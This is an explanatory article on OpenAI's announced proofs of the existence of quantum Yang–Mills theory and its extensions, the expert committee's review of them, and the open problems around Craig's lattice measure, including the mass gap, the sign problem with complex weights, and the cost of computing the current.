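According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the announced proofs extend from pure Yang–Mills theory to QCD and then to a grand unified theory that can describe the Standard Model down to extremely small distances. OpenAI calls such theories "completions of the Standard Model". The hypercharge coupling helps explain why a larger theory would be the goal.

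The proof does not establish the mass gap, which is the other half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. A theory has a mass gap if every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. On a lattice, correlations then fall off as $e^{-mt}$, and the gap $m$ must stay positive in physical units as the spacing goes to zero. Gluons are massless in the classical theory, so the gap must come from their interactions. Simulations show a gap, but it has not been proved. Antipov (2026) still described the prize problem as open on 1 December in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

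OpenAI gave the material to David Gross rather than publishing the proof itself. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong coupling shrinks at short distances. He formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a leading figure in the rigorous construction of quantum field theories, and 4gravitons notes that Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of the larger result on QCD and completions of the Standard Model.

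The committee began with the Lean proof for the pure theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The written proof, which was to follow later, runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

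On 25 November, in a further statement under the same title, Douglas and colleagues reported three main findings:

- The first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory.
- The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.
- The submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

The statement does not explain what was missing from the first theorem. For example, a theorem might establish only that some quantum theory satisfies the axioms, but even a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy them. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory must also connect the axioms to that theory's gauge fields and interactions.

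The committee had drawn criticism for withholding the material during its review. It still considers a short, fixed review period valuable but thinks the physics community should decide on such a policy. Until then, it will not delay releases. Douglas and colleagues therefore published all their remaining OpenAI material, labeled it as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew of.

Neither the 3 November statement nor the 25 November statement mentions Craig's measure or a way to connect it to OpenAI's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but not Yang–Mills theory.

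Inserting the measure into the continuum proof would not be enough to join the two results. Lattice fields all have positive weights in pure Yang–Mills theory at zero theta angle, but the weights are complex with chiral fermions, so a proof would have to show that the path integral does not cancel to zero as the spacing shrinks. It would also need estimates for rough gauge fields, which Craig's classical limit does not provide. A grand unified theory that contains the Standard Model also has chiral fermions, so OpenAI's proof for that theory must deal with them somehow. Comparing the two treatments would be an obvious next step.

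### Complex weights and Monte Carlo sampling

Nobody can yet calculate much with the new definition, even at a fixed lattice spacing. Craig says his formulation is "certainly one of principle, rather than practice".

In QCD, computers approximate the path integral over all gauge fields by generating a sample in which each field appears with a probability proportional to its weight, then averaging over the sample. A few hundred or thousand fields can be enough, even though the integral has an enormous number of dimensions. This method can't be applied directly when the weights are complex, because probabilities must be real.

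One can instead sample with the magnitude $|w|$ of the weight and include its phase $e^{i\varphi}$ in the average:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\langle O\,e^{i\varphi}\rangle_{|w|}}{\langle e^{i\varphi}\rangle_{|w|}}.$$

This formula is exact, but the denominator can be tiny. Suppose a lattice consists of $n$ independent regions, and each contributes a factor of $+1$ with probability 3/4 or $-1$ with probability 1/4. The average factor is 1/2 for one region and $2^{-n}$ for the whole lattice. Each sample is still $+1$ or $-1$, so determining the average to within 10% takes about $100\,(4^n-1)$ samples.

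| Regions | Average sign | Samples for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 102,300 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100 million |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 110 trillion |

This is called the sign problem. Doubling the size of the lattice in all four directions multiplies the number of regions by 16, so faster computers soon stop helping. The problem comes from the theory's complex weights rather than Craig's particular choice of phase, and Witten's version has it too.

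How severe the sign problem would be for the Standard Model is less clear. The phases of the fifteen components nearly cancel for weak fields, leaving only 0.0015 radians in one of Misumi's tests. Reducing the average phase factor to $1/e$ would take about 900,000 independent regions with random phases of that size. But the fields in a simulation would be rougher than those Misumi tested.

### What the current would cost to compute

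A simulation has to compute the phase before the sign problem arises. The most direct method diagonalizes the operators in the comparisons $B_n$. For one SU(5) generation on a lattice with eight sites in each direction, a matrix with $N$ rows takes $16N^2$ bytes to store, and diagonalizing it takes at least on the order of $N^3$ operations. The times in the table assume a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second.

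| Comparison | Rows of the matrix | Storage | Time for one diagonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_0$ | 20 million | 6 petabytes | 2 hours |
| $B_1$ | 1.6 billion | 42 exabytes | 130 years |
| $B_2$ | 131 billion | 270 zettabytes | 70 million years |

Each comparison also requires many values of the interpolation parameter $s$, and getting a phase means adding up the current along a path of gauge fields. Better methods would avoid storing the full matrices by using the fact that the Wilson operator connects only neighboring sites. The comparisons also shrink quickly, so a few levels might suffice. Even so, a simulation would have to repeat the calculation for every gauge field it samples.

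### A polynomial formula for the current

Craig also writes the current as an exact, convergent series of polynomials in the original links. The auxiliary lattices affect only the numerical coefficients, which are the hard part of the calculation but don't depend on the gauge field. After computing them once, one could evaluate the current for each new field just by multiplying and adding link matrices.

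To obtain the polynomials, Craig averages each local contribution to the current over nearby links. For one link, the weight of a displacement $g$ is proportional to

$$\left[\frac{1+\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}(g)/5}{2}\right]^m.$$

This weight is a polynomial in the links, and it concentrates around $g=1$ as $m$ grows. The averages therefore approach the original function. A U(1) version shows how this works. There the weight is proportional to $[(1+\cos\theta)/2]^m$, and averaging the function $\sin\theta$ gives

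$$\frac{m}{m+1}\sin\theta.$$

For $m=1$, 4, 16 and 64, the factor is 0.5, 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98. Craig's series starts with the first average and adds the differences between successive averages. The series works for all admissible fields and does not require a small coupling.

However, the polynomials can be very large. For a contribution that depends on 100 links, their degree can reach $100m+2$. The error bound falls only as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it requires quadrupling $m$. With $m=1{,}024$, the degree can reach 102,402, while the error bound is only 32 times smaller than at $m=1$. Each coefficient is also an integral over all 100 links, which together have 2,400 parameters in SU(5).

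Craig describes how to calculate the coefficients to any desired accuracy in a finite number of operations, with rigorous bounds on the numerical errors. This makes the prescription computable, but he adds that "the practical computational cost remains to be established."

A finite number of terms also gives only an approximate measure. With exact coefficients, the truncated current still rotates correctly with the color axes, but it need not satisfy the divergence equation or $W=\mathcal T$. The phase can then depend on the path used to compute it, and the measure is no longer exactly gauge-invariant. Craig proves that the phase error is at most

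$$C\,V\,\ell\left(e^{-\lambda r}+2^{-k}\right),$$

where $V$ is the number of lattice sites, $\ell$ the length of the path, $r$ the largest range kept, and $k$ the number of averaging corrections. The constants $C$ and $\lambda$ are positive and do not depend on the gauge field. On a fixed lattice, the error therefore goes to zero as one adds terms, and the fermion amplitudes converge to their exact values, even when the Dirac operator has zero modes. On a larger lattice, one needs more terms for the same accuracy.
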